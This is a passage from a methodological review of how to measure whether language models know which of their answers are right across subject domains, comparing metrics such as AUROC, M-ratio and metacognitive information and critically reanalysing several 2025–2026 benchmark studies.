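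| Domain | M-ratio, compressed | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, compressed | AUROC, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | .61 | 1.54 | .71 | .68 |
| History | .62 | .47 | .67 | .67 |
| Geography | 1.21 | .80 | .63 | .67 |
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | .62 | .64 |

Arts went from the worst domain to the best by M-ratio when the format changed. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of .00 between the two formats. The published figures give −.20, but the difference is unimportant with only four domains. The order of the domains by AUROC was the same in both formats.

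Cacioli concludes that the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones was stable, and that quantisation distorted the M-ratio by changing d′ more in some domains than in others. This is only part of the explanation, because meta-d′ was unsteady too. In arts, d′ fell from .89 to .56, while meta-d′ rose from .54 to .86 even though the AUROC declined slightly.

The questions were open-ended, so these d′ values came from confidence bins and did not measure difficulty. In the 16-bit format, the model was more accurate in geography than in history (71% against 67%), but its d′ was lower in geography. All eight d′ values were also below 1, where even a properly calculated M-ratio is unstable. The comparison is therefore a good reason not to use the M-ratio for open-ended questions, but it provides little evidence about two-choice tasks.

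The perfect match is also weaker evidence for the AUROC than it seems. In the 16-bit format, arts, history and geography were within .012 of one another, and each figure has a standard error of about .02, so the order of those three could easily have been different.

### Turning multiple-choice questions into pairs

Multiple-choice questions can be turned into a real two-choice task. In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) paired the correct option with each wrong one and asked about every pair in both orders, so a question with four options became six questions. They then calculated the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings, and divided it by the model's actual d′.

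This is almost the same as the M-ratio, as Servajean and Servajean also point out. The main difference is that Wang and colleagues hold the criterion, c, fixed during the fit, while the standard method holds c/d′ fixed. The two methods are the same for a model that doesn't lean towards either option.

The researchers tested three older models on eight sets of questions, from mathematics to business ethics. Averaged over three ways of obtaining confidence, GPT-4 scored .55, GPT-3.5 .48 and Llama 2 70B .32. The method mattered more than the model. GPT-4 scored .36 when it stated its confidence as a number and .72 when the researchers measured how often its repeated answers agreed.

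For any one model and method, the scores hardly changed across question sets. When GPT-3.5 stated a number, all eight scores were between .319 and .328. Wang and colleagues take this stability as evidence that they have separated self-assessment from difficulty. But a measure that always gave the same number would be just as stable, and these scores vary less than chance should allow. Going by the intervals that Servajean and Servajean report, even with 10,000 questions per set, the highest and lowest of eight scores would differ by about .08, about nine times the difference Wang and colleagues found. Someone needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on its finding that self-assessment is equally efficient in every domain.

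The pairing is still useful, but it has two drawbacks. Removing most of the wrong options makes the task easier and may change how the model approaches it. The six versions of a question also share the same content, so they provide less evidence than six separate questions would.

### Normalised metacognitive information

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes a measure that needs no bell curves and works for any kind of question. It asks how much uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once we know the confidence. If a share p of the answers is right, the uncertainty in bits is

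h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 1 bit when half the answers are right and 0 when all of them are. Metacognitive information is this uncertainty over all answers minus the average uncertainty within each level of confidence. Dividing it by the uncertainty over all answers gives normalised metacognitive information, which ranges from 0 when confidence gives no information about correctness to 1 when it identifies every error.

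In the example comparing law with physics and medicine, the model got 80 of 100 law questions right, so the starting uncertainty is h(.80) = .722 bits. It gave 65 answers 90% confidence and got 60 of them right, which leaves h(.923) = .391 bits. It gave the other 35 answers 60% confidence and got 20 right, which leaves h(.571) = .985 bits. The weighted average is .65 × .391 + .35 × .985 = .599 bits. Knowing the model's confidence therefore removes .123 of the .722 bits, a fraction of about .17. The fraction is about .16 for a person in one of Dayan's examples who judged which way a striped patch was tilted.

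Medicine also scores .17, because adding ten points to every confidence doesn't change which answers have the same confidence. Physics scores 0. Like resolution in the Brier score, the measure is the same whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence, so the firm should check that it rises.

Small samples inflate the result, because some levels of confidence will always match the errors by luck. With 100 answers, 80% of them right, and eight levels of confidence, a useless signal would score about .07 on average. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* corrects for this by shuffling the confidences among the answers 2,000 times and subtracting the average shuffled score from the original score. After this correction, the four models it tested scored between .15 and .30 on TriviaQA. The measure also rises with the number of levels, so the firm should use the same number in every domain.

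Dividing by the starting uncertainty doesn't remove the effect of difficulty. Ideal observers with d′ values of 1, 2 and 3 would score about .06, .19 and .32, although all three use their evidence perfectly. Dayan offers another version that divides by the information an ideal observer with the same d′ would provide, which gives all three observers a score of 1. But that version requires a d′, so it can only be used with two-choice tasks. In Cacioli's data, normalised metacognitive information ranked the four models in the same order as the AUROC did on both sets of open-ended questions.

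The firm can't divide out the difficulty of open-ended questions, but it can choose questions that make the domains equally hard. It could use other models' results to select harder legal questions and easier physics ones until it expects about 75% accuracy in both domains. If its own model is then about equally accurate in both, the two AUROCs are comparable. The comparison applies only to questions of that difficulty.

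| Task or purpose | Measure to use | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which answers to check | AUROC within each domain, uncorrected | A low score may only mean that the domain is hard |
| Two-choice questions, about 70–90% right | M-ratio, with the AUROC beside it | Needs thousands of questions of similar difficulty |
| Two-choice questions, near chance or nearly all right | AUROC, or new questions of medium difficulty | The M-ratio is unstable |
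| Multiple-choice questions | AUROC on domains matched for difficulty, or pairs of options and the M-ratio | Pairing changes the task |
| Open-ended questions | AUROC or normalised metacognitive information, on domains matched for difficulty | Neither measure corrects for difficulty by itself |

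## Comparing domains within a model and what has been found

Suppose the patent firm measures an AUROC of .80 in law and .70 in physics, on questions of similar difficulty. It can't yet conclude that the model is better at judging its legal answers than its physics answers, because two tests of the same domain would also give different scores.

### Four checks on a difference between domains

The firm should start with a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores. If the standard errors are .04 in law and .05 in physics, the standard error of the difference is √(.04² + .05²) = .064. The gap of .10 has a 95% interval from −.03 to .23, so the model may be equally good in both. Checking whether the two domains' intervals overlap is less reliable. For example, scores of .82 and .69, each with a standard error of .04, have overlapping intervals (.74 to .90 and .61 to .77), but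 the interval for their difference runs from .02 to .24, which excludes zero. If several questions concern the same court case, the firm should resample them as a group, because misreading the case once could make the model fail them all.

A profile over several domains needs a second check, called split-half reliability. The firm randomly divides each domain's questions into two halves, calculates the AUROCs in each half and correlates the two sets of scores. Here is an invented example:

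| | Law | Medicine | History | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | .82 | .76 | .72 | .70 |
| Second half | .71 | .78 | .69 | .74 |

The correlation is −.03. Law comes first in one half and third in the other, so a claim that law is the model's best domain would depend on which questions were in the test. Chance can make the correlation from a single split too high or too low, so the firm should repeat the split many times and take the median. Half a test is also less reliable than a whole one. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), estimates the reliability of the full test from the correlation r between halves, so a correlation of .50 becomes .67. A low result can mean that the scores are noisy or that the domains hardly differ, and in either case the firm has no basis for ranking the domains.

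Cacioli used neither check in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, which describes many of the 20 models it tested as monitoring themselves well on some kinds of task and badly on others. Each task had 60 to 116 questions, and each model answered them once. Cacioli acknowledged that some of the differences might be noise.

The third check corrects for the number of comparisons. Six domains make 15 pairs. If the domains did not differ and the 15 tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one test was significant at the 5% level. Holm's method prevents this by adjusting the p-values in order from smallest to largest. It multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result above .05. Suppose three pairs have p-values of .012, .030 and .040. The first becomes .036 and is significant. The second becomes .060,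 so the firm stops there and does not treat the domains in either of the other two pairs as different.

Finally, a hierarchical model pulls noisy scores towards the average. In its simplest form,

adjusted score = m + B × (x − m), where B = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

x is a domain's measured score, SE is its standard error, m is the average over domains, and τ is the standard deviation of the domains' true scores. Suppose m is .72 and τ is .05. Physics scores .60 with a standard error of .05, so B is .5 and the adjusted score is .66. Medicine scores .80, but it has so few errors that its standard error is .10. Its B is .2, and its adjusted score is .74.

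The firm has to estimate τ from the data. If the measured scores have a standard deviation of .07 and a typical standard error of .05, then τ is about √(.07² − .05²) = .05. If the scores vary no more than their standard errors predict, the estimate of τ is zero and every domain's estimate is the average score. Six domains are too few to estimate τ well, so it is better to analyze many language models together, with one effect for each model, one for each domain and one for each combination of the two.

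### Thirty-three models on MMLU

Cacioli applied the first three checks in the 33-model study, which has 46,157 usable answers with a stated confidence. These are the averages over the models:

| MMLU domain | Mean AUROC | Models with their best score here | Models with their worst score here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | .750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | .703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | .697 | 4 | 9 |
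| Humanities | .688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | .662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | .655 | 2 | 7 |

After Holm's correction, applied subjects were ahead of every domain except factual recall, and no other pair differed significantly. The lead over factual recall had an uncorrected p-value of .014, which would look convincing by itself, but it was the sixth smallest of the 15 p-values, so Holm's method multiplied it by ten.

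The top and bottom of the order were stable when Cacioli resampled the answers 500 times. Applied subjects came first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science were each in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. Applied subjects were also the hardest, with an average accuracy of 83%, while humanities were the easiest, with 92%. AUROCs usually rise with accuracy, so difficulty doesn't explain the applied subjects' lead, and correcting for it would probably increase that lead.

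However, all the models answered the same questions. If a few science questions mislead nearly every model, they lower those models' science scores together, and resampling each model's answers separately won't reveal this. Comparing whole subjects is a harder test, and the applied subjects' lead was weaker on it. Cacioli ranked 47 subjects by AUROC, with 1 as the best. Applied subjects had an average rank of 19.6, science subjects 21.1 and formal subjects 28.8. Applied subjects did not rank significantly higher than the other two groups combined (p = .18).

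Individual models' profiles were much less stable than the averages. The median correlation between halves was .157, which gives an estimated reliability of .27 for the full test under the Spearman–Brown formula. Taking each model's median over 100 splits gave a typical correlation of only .076. Based on the first figure, a reliability of .80 would require about 2,700 questions per domain instead of 250, and only three of the six MMLU domains have that many. The models' overall AUROCs were much more stable, correlating at .868 between halves. The study can therefore show which models have more informative confidence, but it can't show in which domains a given model's confidence is most informative.

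Rerunning the same questions can make a profile look more reliable than it is. When Cacioli tested GLM-5 again on its original 598 questions, the six domain scores correlated at .75 with those from the first run. This shows that the model behaves consistently on the same questions, but new questions could still produce a different profile.

Cacioli found one sign that the profiles contain more than noise. With each model's average removed, the profiles of models from the same family correlated at .41, compared with .09 for models from different families. Only Anthropic's eight models showed a within-family similarity that remained significant after Holm's correction. Related models may also fail the same questions, which would make their profiles similar on this test but not necessarily on another.

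### The largest gap, in Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the widest spread of any model, with an AUROC of .889 in applied subjects and .485 in natural science. The .40 gap is more than four times the average of .09. Cacioli concludes that the gap is not sampling noise because the two intervals do not overlap. The applied interval starts at .794, and the science interval ends at .497.

The science interval is too narrow, though, because the model made only seven science errors and probably gave them all its top confidence. If it gave top confidence to 65% of its science errors in the long run, it would still give it to all seven about 5% of the time, and its true AUROC could be as high as .67, roughly the average for all the models.

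This gap also stood out from many others, because comparing every pair of domains within each of the 33 models gives 495 gaps. Even if no domains differed, about 25 of these would look significant at the 5% level, and the largest would tend to be one that chance had exaggerated.

Cacioli did not fit a hierarchical model, but the published scores allow a rough version. The gaps between applied subjects and natural science have a standard deviation of .094 across the models. A typical interval for one domain is .20 wide, so the standard error of one model's gap is about .073. This gives a τ of .06 and a B of .4, which would shrink Gemini's gap from .40 to about .21. A full analysis would shrink it further, because Gemini made only seven errors and its gap is therefore less certain than most. Gemini's confidence is probably less informative in science, since even .67 is well below .794, but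 the size of the difference is too uncertain to rely on.

Gemini's narrow science interval seems to have distorted one of the study's averages. When Cacioli gave more weight to scores with narrower intervals, the average for natural science fell from .662 to .534, and Gemini alone probably received about half the weight.

### Four small models on TriviaQA

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* uses a different confidence signal, the average log-probability of the words in the answer. Its 224,000 trials come from four models answering 8,000 open-ended questions at seven temperatures. The comparison of domains is much smaller than that total suggests, because it covers only TriviaQA at one temperature, with 634 science questions per model. The corrected values of normalised metacognitive information (higher is better) are as follows:

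| TriviaQA domain | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B base | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture | .345 | .303 | .331 | .275 |
| Arts and literature | .314 | .213 | .324 | .191 |
| Sports | .350 | .213 | .269 | .127 |
| History and politics | .244 | .192 | .297 | .143 |
| Geography | .241 | .184 | .284 | .084 |
| Science and technology | .140 | .148 | .256 | .079 |

All four models scored lowest in science and technology. The gap is large for Llama 3 8B Instruct, but Gemma's science score is only .005 below its geography score, far too little to separate the two. The four models answered the same questions, and two of them are versions of the same Llama model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

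All the models were more accurate when they answered only the half of the questions where their confidence was highest. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for the Llama base model (26.3 points before rounding), from 58.4% to 82.8% for Llama Instruct and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. Mistral's gain must be between Gemma's 17.4 points and Llama Instruct's 24.4, because the gains follow the same order as the models' overall metacognitive information. The paper's remark that Mistral benefits most doesn't fit the corrected results. The gains were measured across all subjects together, so they may come partly from dropping more questions in the harder subjects.

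### How far the two studies agree

Both studies put science at or near the bottom, which is encouraging because they used very different confidence signals. One study used the confidence that 33 commercial and open models of very different sizes stated on multiple-choice questions. The other used word probabilities from four small open models on open-ended questions.

The TriviaQA and MMLU results agree on little else, partly because their domains hardly match. TriviaQA has no formal reasoning and nothing like the applied subjects that ranked highest on MMLU. Where domains do correspond, the results agree only loosely. Science was below arts and history for every model on TriviaQA, but on MMLU its average was only .026 below humanities, a difference that chance could easily produce.

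A third study found nearly the opposite for one of the MMLU models. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 TriviaQA questions, 500 mathematics problems from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles. Each model gave its confidence as a percentage before attempting each question, and again after reasoning through it and seeing its own answer.

| Model | Subject | AUROC before answering | AUROC after answering |
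|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | .567 | .606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | .719 | .751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | .679 | .690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | .656 | .703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | .500 | .791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | .767 | .695 |

After answering, GPT-5.4 judged its own performance more accurately in mathematics than in trivia, by .145 (interval about .07 to .22). On MMLU, its AUROC was .778 in factual recall and .539 in formal reasoning. Claude's self-judgments were least accurate in mathematics when Kale asked for them before it answered, and most accurate in mathematics when Kale asked afterwards, although that later lead over trivia is within the margin of error.

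Two details of the method may have favoured mathematics. Kale limited each answer to 450 tokens, which is short for a worked solution. A model shown its own unfinished proof could easily classify it as a failure, which would raise the AUROC for mathematics. The study also graded the English answers by matching them to the answer key. If the matching missed some correct trivia answers, it would have counted confident right answers as errors and lowered the trivia score.

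### Other languages and medicine

Kale also had the three sets of questions translated into Marathi, a language of western India. Translation raised the expected calibration error by at most 5.1 percentage points. Native speakers then wrote 201 new questions about local news events, and both models were much worse calibrated on these. Measured after the models answered, GPT-5.4's calibration error was 28.7 points, compared with 19.4 on English trivia, and Claude's was 25.5, compared with 7.7.

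It is less clear that the models became worse at telling their right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.4's AUROC was .579 on the local questions and .606 on English trivia, and Claude's was .616 compared with .703. With only 201 local questions, both drops could be due to chance. Kale adds that the local questions differ from the translated ones in several ways, so local knowledge alone may not explain the poorer calibration. For the patent firm, a translated test may therefore be a poor guide to the model's confidence on questions about, say, Indian patent practice.

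Liu and colleagues describe MetaMedQA, a medical benchmark that includes questions about invented conditions and questions with faulty wording, to test whether models notice that they can't answer. They list it among the studies that found models lacking this ability. But a test of medicine alone can't show whether models are worse at this in medicine than in other domains.

### Declining to answer by subject

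AA-Omniscience, the set of difficult factual questions from six fields of work, measures self-knowledge by which questions models decline to answer. The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues calculate a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%.

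In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, and revised faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so the scores can't be compared with those from the launch. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results from around the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

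These figures cover all subjects together. Jackson and colleagues also report which model had the best net score in each domain. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. This could help the firm choose a model for legal work, but a high net score in law may just mean that the model knows a lot of law. Artificial Analysis's domain chart also colours each score relative to other models in the same domain, so it doesn't show where any one model is best at recognising what it doesn't know.

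Abstention rates for each subject would not settle this either. Suppose the firm's model gives these results on 100 questions in each domain:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60% |
| Physics | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 20% |

In physics, the model seems better at declining questions it would get wrong, but it may just be declining more often. To find out, the firm can ask the 40 declined physics questions again and require an answer. If the model gets four right, it was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong. If it gets 33 right, it is about as accurate on those questions as on the ones it chose to answer (50 out of 60), so its decisions to decline did not separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

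### One ability or many

Psychologists have asked whether people have a single capacity for judging their own performance or separate ones for different kinds of task. They usually test this by checking whether people who judge themselves well on one task also do so on another. Comparing how well people judge themselves on average in each task doesn't answer this question, since everyone could find their performance easier to judge on vision tasks than on memory tasks even if they used a single ability for both.

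Evidence is mixed on whether people who judge their own performance well in one domain also do so in others. Rouault, McWilliams and colleagues (2018), in *Human metacognition across domains*, combined earlier studies and found that people's ability to judge their own perception was correlated across the senses, but not with their ability to judge their own memory. They warned that the studies may have been too small to detect such a correlation. Brain imaging showed some activity common to different tasks and some specific to each. Mazancieux and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, then tested 181 people on four tasks covering perception, memory and executive function. They used a hierarchical model to reduce the noise in each person's scores, and found that people with higher metacognitive efficiency on one task tended to have higher efficiency on others. In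 their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues still describe the question as contested.

Liu and colleagues found no work on whether a single mechanism is responsible in language models. They cite an early version of the TriviaQA study as evidence that models' efficiency differs between domains, but that version used the M-ratio on open-ended questions and had the grading error. Even without those problems, it could not answer the psychologists' question about a single mechanism, because it compared average levels.

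Across the 33 models, the published MMLU AUROCs for applied subjects and natural science correlate at about .58, so models that judge themselves well in one tend to do so in the other. Much of this correlation comes from four Gemma 3 models that had low AUROCs in nearly every domain. Without them it is about .35, with an interval that just includes zero. Noise in the scores lowers the correlation, as it may have done in the human studies. The subject-level correlations were no higher within domains than between them, which also fits a general ability better than six separate ones. But these scores, unlike those in the human studies, aren't corrected for difficulty, so some of the shared variation could come from differences in how much the models know.

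### Why domains might differ

Cacioli suggests that questions in law, medicine and accounting often depend on a specific fact, which the model either has or doesn't, and that this may leave a clear internal signal. In formal reasoning, each step can look plausible even when the final answer is wrong. Cacioli presents this as a hypothesis, because the study didn't examine the models' internal states.

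Other results don't fit this explanation well. TriviaQA's science questions also require factual answers, yet science was the weakest domain there. Kale had two annotators sort 200 wrong answers by type of error. The models were least confident when their reasoning had failed and most confident when they had made up a fact or misused a theorem, where their confidence averaged 76% even after answering. If models usually had trouble noticing mistakes in multi-step reasoning, we would expect the reverse.

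The format of the questions may explain more. On MMLU, the prompt asked for a letter and a confidence straight away, while Kale let the models write out their reasoning and judge it in a separate request. A written solution contains evidence that a letter alone doesn't, such as a step that contradicts an earlier one. This could help a model much more in mathematics than in trivia, and it would explain why Claude's AUROC in mathematics rose from .500 to .791 once it had an answer to look at. However, Claude became worse at judging its answers to logic puzzles after reasoning through them, which this doesn't explain. Multiple choice also allows lucky guesses, which lower the AUROC most where a model guesses most often.

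If mistakes in the answer key make up a larger share of recorded errors in some domains than in others, a model's AUROC could differ between domains even if it judged itself equally well in all of them. Suppose its true AUROC is .80 in two domains of 250 questions each, and in each domain the answer key marks five of its confident correct answers as wrong. A domain with the average accuracy of the applied subjects would have about 43 recorded errors, and the five false ones would lower the AUROC to about .77. A domain as easy as the humanities would have only about 20 recorded errors, and the five false ones would lower the AUROC to about .73. The resulting gap is .04, compared with a measured gap of .06 between the applied subjects and the humanities.

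The range of subjects within a domain also affects its AUROC. If a model is much better at accounting than at law and its confidence reflects this, pooling the two subjects raises the AUROC. This may be why the applied subjects' lead shrank when Cacioli compared subjects separately.

The firm can test some of these explanations on its own questions. It could ask the same physics problems as multiple choice and as open questions, with and without written reasoning, and have a physicist check the answer key for every high-confidence error. If physics still remained behind law in all four versions, on questions of similar difficulty, the format and the answer key would no longer plausibly explain the gap.

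## Testing what a model says about a whole domain

Comparing physics with law in this way takes hundreds of graded answers, so the patent firm may prefer to ask the model how good it is at each. The model's statement about a whole domain is a domain claim, and its claims for several domains make up a claimed profile. The firm still needs some graded answers to check the claims, but fewer than for an AUROC, because it is now checking accuracy, and right and wrong answers are equally useful for that.

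### Ways of asking

The firm can check the most if it asks the model to predict its percentage accuracy in each subject. LADDER (Yin et al., October 2026) listed all 20 MMLU subjects in a single request and specified multiple-choice accuracy. Stating the format helps because guessing earns 25% on questions with four options and almost nothing on open-ended ones. The firm should also repeat the request with the subjects in a different order, in case the order affects the predictions.

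The firm could instead ask the model to rank the subjects, or ask which of two it would do better in. Neither method shows how accurate the model thinks it is, and both make it choose even if it expects no difference. Paired comparisons are easy to answer, but 20 subjects make 190 pairs, or 380 requests if the firm asks about each pair in both orders. The extra requests may be worthwhile, because in *Strangers to Themselves* paired comparisons scored .29 for agreement with measured results, while plain self-reports of capability scored only .06. Models that saw the test questions before predicting their results scored .43.

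Sample questions help because a model can't tell how hard a test is from the name of its subject. GPT-5.4's claimed accuracy on MMLU averaged about 84%, and it got 83% of the questions right. Yin and colleagues also asked for claims in ten categories of the harder MMLU-Pro, where GPT-5.4's claims again averaged 84% but its accuracy was 60%. The close match on MMLU may therefore have been partly luck. GPT-5.5 did lower its average claim, from about 87% on MMLU to 76% on MMLU-Pro, as its accuracy fell from 93% to 86%.

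The firm should pick the samples at random and leave them out of the graded test. It should also use the same number in every domain, since a model that sees more physics questions than legal ones has more to base its physics claim on.

### Scoring level, shape and order

If c is the claim for a domain, a is the measured accuracy, and there are D domains, then

level error = (1/D) × Σ (c − a)

shape error = (1/D) × Σ |(c − average claim) − (a − average accuracy)|

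A negative level error means that the model underestimates itself. Suppose the firm's model gets 90% right in law, 80% in medicine, 60% in history and 50% in physics. Here are four profiles it might claim:

| Claim for law, medicine, history, physics | Level error | Shape error | Mean error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 60, 40, 30 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 70, 70, 70, 70 | 0 | 15 | 15 | Undefined |
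| 72, 71, 69, 68 | 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 1 |
| 80, 90, 50, 60 | 0 | 10 | 10 | .6 |

The mean error is the average gap between claimed and actual accuracy, whether the claim is too high or too low. The claim of 70, 60, 40 and 30% has the largest mean error of the four, even though each figure is exactly 20 points too low, so the differences between domains are correct. The flat claim of 70% in every domain has a smaller mean error but doesn't show which domains are weak.

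Rank correlation compares the order of the claims with the order of the accuracies:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ (difference in rank)² / (D × (D² − 1))

The rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps, so a claim of 72, 71, 69 and 68% gets a perfect score even though it makes law and physics look almost equally safe. The claim of 80, 90, 50 and 60% scores lower because it swaps two pairs of neighbours, but it gives a much better idea of how far physics lags behind law. The rank correlation is also undefined for a flat claim. The firm should therefore report all three measures and always compare the shape error with that of a flat claim.

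If the firm squares the errors, their mean equals the squared level error plus the average squared shape error. This is 400 + 0 for the claim that is 20 points too low and 0 + 250 for the flat claim. Without squaring, the level and shape errors don't add up to the mean error.

### Eighteen models and 20 subjects

Yin and colleagues gave each model 50 sessions of 50 questions and compared estimates of its accuracy under five conditions. Their score is 1 minus the mean error, so the first two claims in the example would score .80 and .85.

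| Condition | What the estimate is based on | Scores across the 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing: 50% for every subject | .54 to .75 |
| L1 | The model's own claim, with no record of its answers | .32 to .90 |
| L2 | The session's questions and a simulated user's comments | .41 to .84 when the model reads them |
| L3 | A count of the correct results | 1 by definition |
| L4 | The correct accuracies, which the model only has to repeat | 1 for every model |

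Only L1 tests what a model can say about itself unaided. The models' claims beat a fixed guess of 50% for 14 of the 18 models, but that guess is easy to beat because 15 of the models answered at least 75% of the questions correctly. The four models whose claims did worse than the fixed guess were the three least accurate models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A flat profile, which gives every subject the same figure, is much harder to beat when that figure is at the right level. For five of the models, the researchers also calculated a flat profile from the correct results of each session. It missed GPT-5.5's accuracies by 11.5 points on average, while the model's own claims missed by 14.2. The flat profile did better for the other four models too. It had the advantage of being based on the session's overall results, but it contained no information about individual subjects.

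A flat profile also did well when it was based only on the users' comments, partly because the program reading them recognised only about 22% of the clear approvals and corrections, leaving very little evidence about any one subject. With better rules for reading the comments, the flat profile came first for 11 models instead of 14.

Capable models can summarise an accurate record of their own results. When three models read the correct results for 398 questions, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored .989 and .995, while the small Qwen2.5-7B scored .835. But a firm with such a record can count the right answers itself.

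GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro seem to illustrate the difference between level and shape. GPT-5.5's claims were 6 points too low on average and DeepSeek's were 68 points too low, but GPT-5.5's shape error of 10.6 points was nearly the same as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's claims seem to have reflected its strengths and weaknesses as well as GPT-5.5's did, and to have needed only a correction for being too low overall.

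DeepSeek's claims averaged about 25%, the expected score from guessing on a four-option test. With all its sessions combined, its shape error was 5.6 points, the same as a flat profile's, so it probably claimed 25% for every subject. The prompt began by telling the model to estimate without any history or results, and DeepSeek may have taken this to mean that it should assume it knew nothing. On MMLU-Pro, its claims ranged from 75% to 95%, and their average was almost exactly right.

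### How much of the shape error is chance

Each session had only two or three questions per subject, and the researchers scored the subjects that had at least two answers. Two answers can only give an accuracy of 0, 50 or 100%. Even if a model's true accuracy is 93%, a claim of 93% is scored as 7 points off when both answers are right and 43 points off when one is wrong.

We can estimate how much this matters by assuming that each question's subject was random and that a model's real accuracy varies across subjects about as much as its combined results do. At GPT-5.5's level of accuracy, a model that knew its exact accuracy in every subject would still have a shape error of about 10 points, and a flat claim would have one of about 11. GPT-5.5's shape error is 10.6 points, so we can't tell from the session scores whether it knows everything about its strengths and weaknesses or nothing.

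GPT-5.4's shape error of 19.5 points is also mostly chance, though it looked poor next to the model's near-perfect level. At GPT-5.4's lower accuracy, exact claims would give a shape error of about 17 points, and a flat claim would give about 19.

Combining each model's sessions gives a fairer test, although the pool held only 25 different questions per subject. On this test, the claims of five of the 18 models had a smaller shape error than a flat profile, two of them by a tenth of a point. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tied with the flat profile, and the other 12 models did worse. GPT-5.5 had the largest advantage, with an error of 4.2 points against 5.1 for the flat profile. Even exact claims would miss by about 4 points with so few questions, so GPT-5.5's claims may be very good, but a lead of 0.9 points over 20 subjects could easily be luck.

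A model can lose to a flat profile and still know something about its strengths. Suppose r is the ordinary correlation between claims and accuracies, and s_c and s_a are their standard deviations across domains. The average squared shape error is

s_c² − 2 × r × s_c × s_a + s_a²

A flat profile has no spread, so its error is s_a². The model's claims have a smaller error only if r is greater than s_c / (2 × s_a). If the claims vary as much as the real accuracies, the correlation has to be above .5. With that much variation, a model with a correlation of .4 has useful information but exaggerates the differences between domains. Moving its claims closer to their average would make them more accurate than a flat profile.

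The firm can remove much of the noise from its own results by subtracting the squared standard error. On average, the squared gap between a claim and the measured accuracy is the squared gap between the claim and the real accuracy, plus the squared standard error. If the typical shape error (the square root of the average squared error) is 14 points and the standard error is 10, the claims are off by about √(14² − 10²) ≈ 10 points.

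### Claims about other tests and new questions

For MMLU-Pro, Yin and colleagues published the claims and accuracies of eight models in each of the ten categories, so we can correlate the two across categories. The correlation is between .28 and .47 for six of the models, −.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −.46 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 made its lowest claims in engineering, physics, mathematics and chemistry, at 68% to 72%, but it answered all the physics questions and 93% of the mathematics questions correctly.

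With ten categories, a correlation must reach about .63 to differ significantly from zero, and none of these does. Each accuracy is also based on 15 questions, which gives a standard error of about 9 points for the better models. The mostly positive correlations are weak evidence that models know a little about which categories they do well in, but GPT-5.5's result suggests that a good profile on one test may not carry over to another.

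The same eight models also made claims about ten tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles. On putting words in alphabetical order, Claude Sonnet 4.6 claimed 80% and scored zero, and Claude Opus 4.6 claimed 94% and scored 13%. These are the largest gaps between claim and score in the results, but they may come from the grading. The grader required the exact target text, so it could have failed a correctly sorted list with commas or line breaks. GPT-5.5 got all 15 of these questions right. The firm should read a few of the answers before concluding that a model has a blind spot.

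A model's claims about a domain are most useful if they predict how it will do on questions it hasn't answered yet. Yin and colleagues tested this with six small Qwen models that could use tools. For comparison, they calculated each model's overall accuracy on the first four questions in every subject and used that single figure to predict its accuracy on the next four in each subject. The model's own claims predicted the new results better than this figure in only one of the six setups.

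This test favoured the flat prediction, which started with the right overall accuracy, and it had little power to detect whether a model knew which subjects it was good at. With four questions and a real accuracy of 80%, even a prediction of exactly 80% misses the measured score by 16 points on average. The flat predictions missed by 17 to 24 points, so there was little room for improvement. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for the far larger models that a firm would probably use.

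### Building a profile from single judgments

Psychologists have studied how people form such overall estimates. *The future of metacognition research* describes a hierarchy in which a student's confidence in one answer affects their estimate of their overall exam result, which in turn affects their view of their academic ability.

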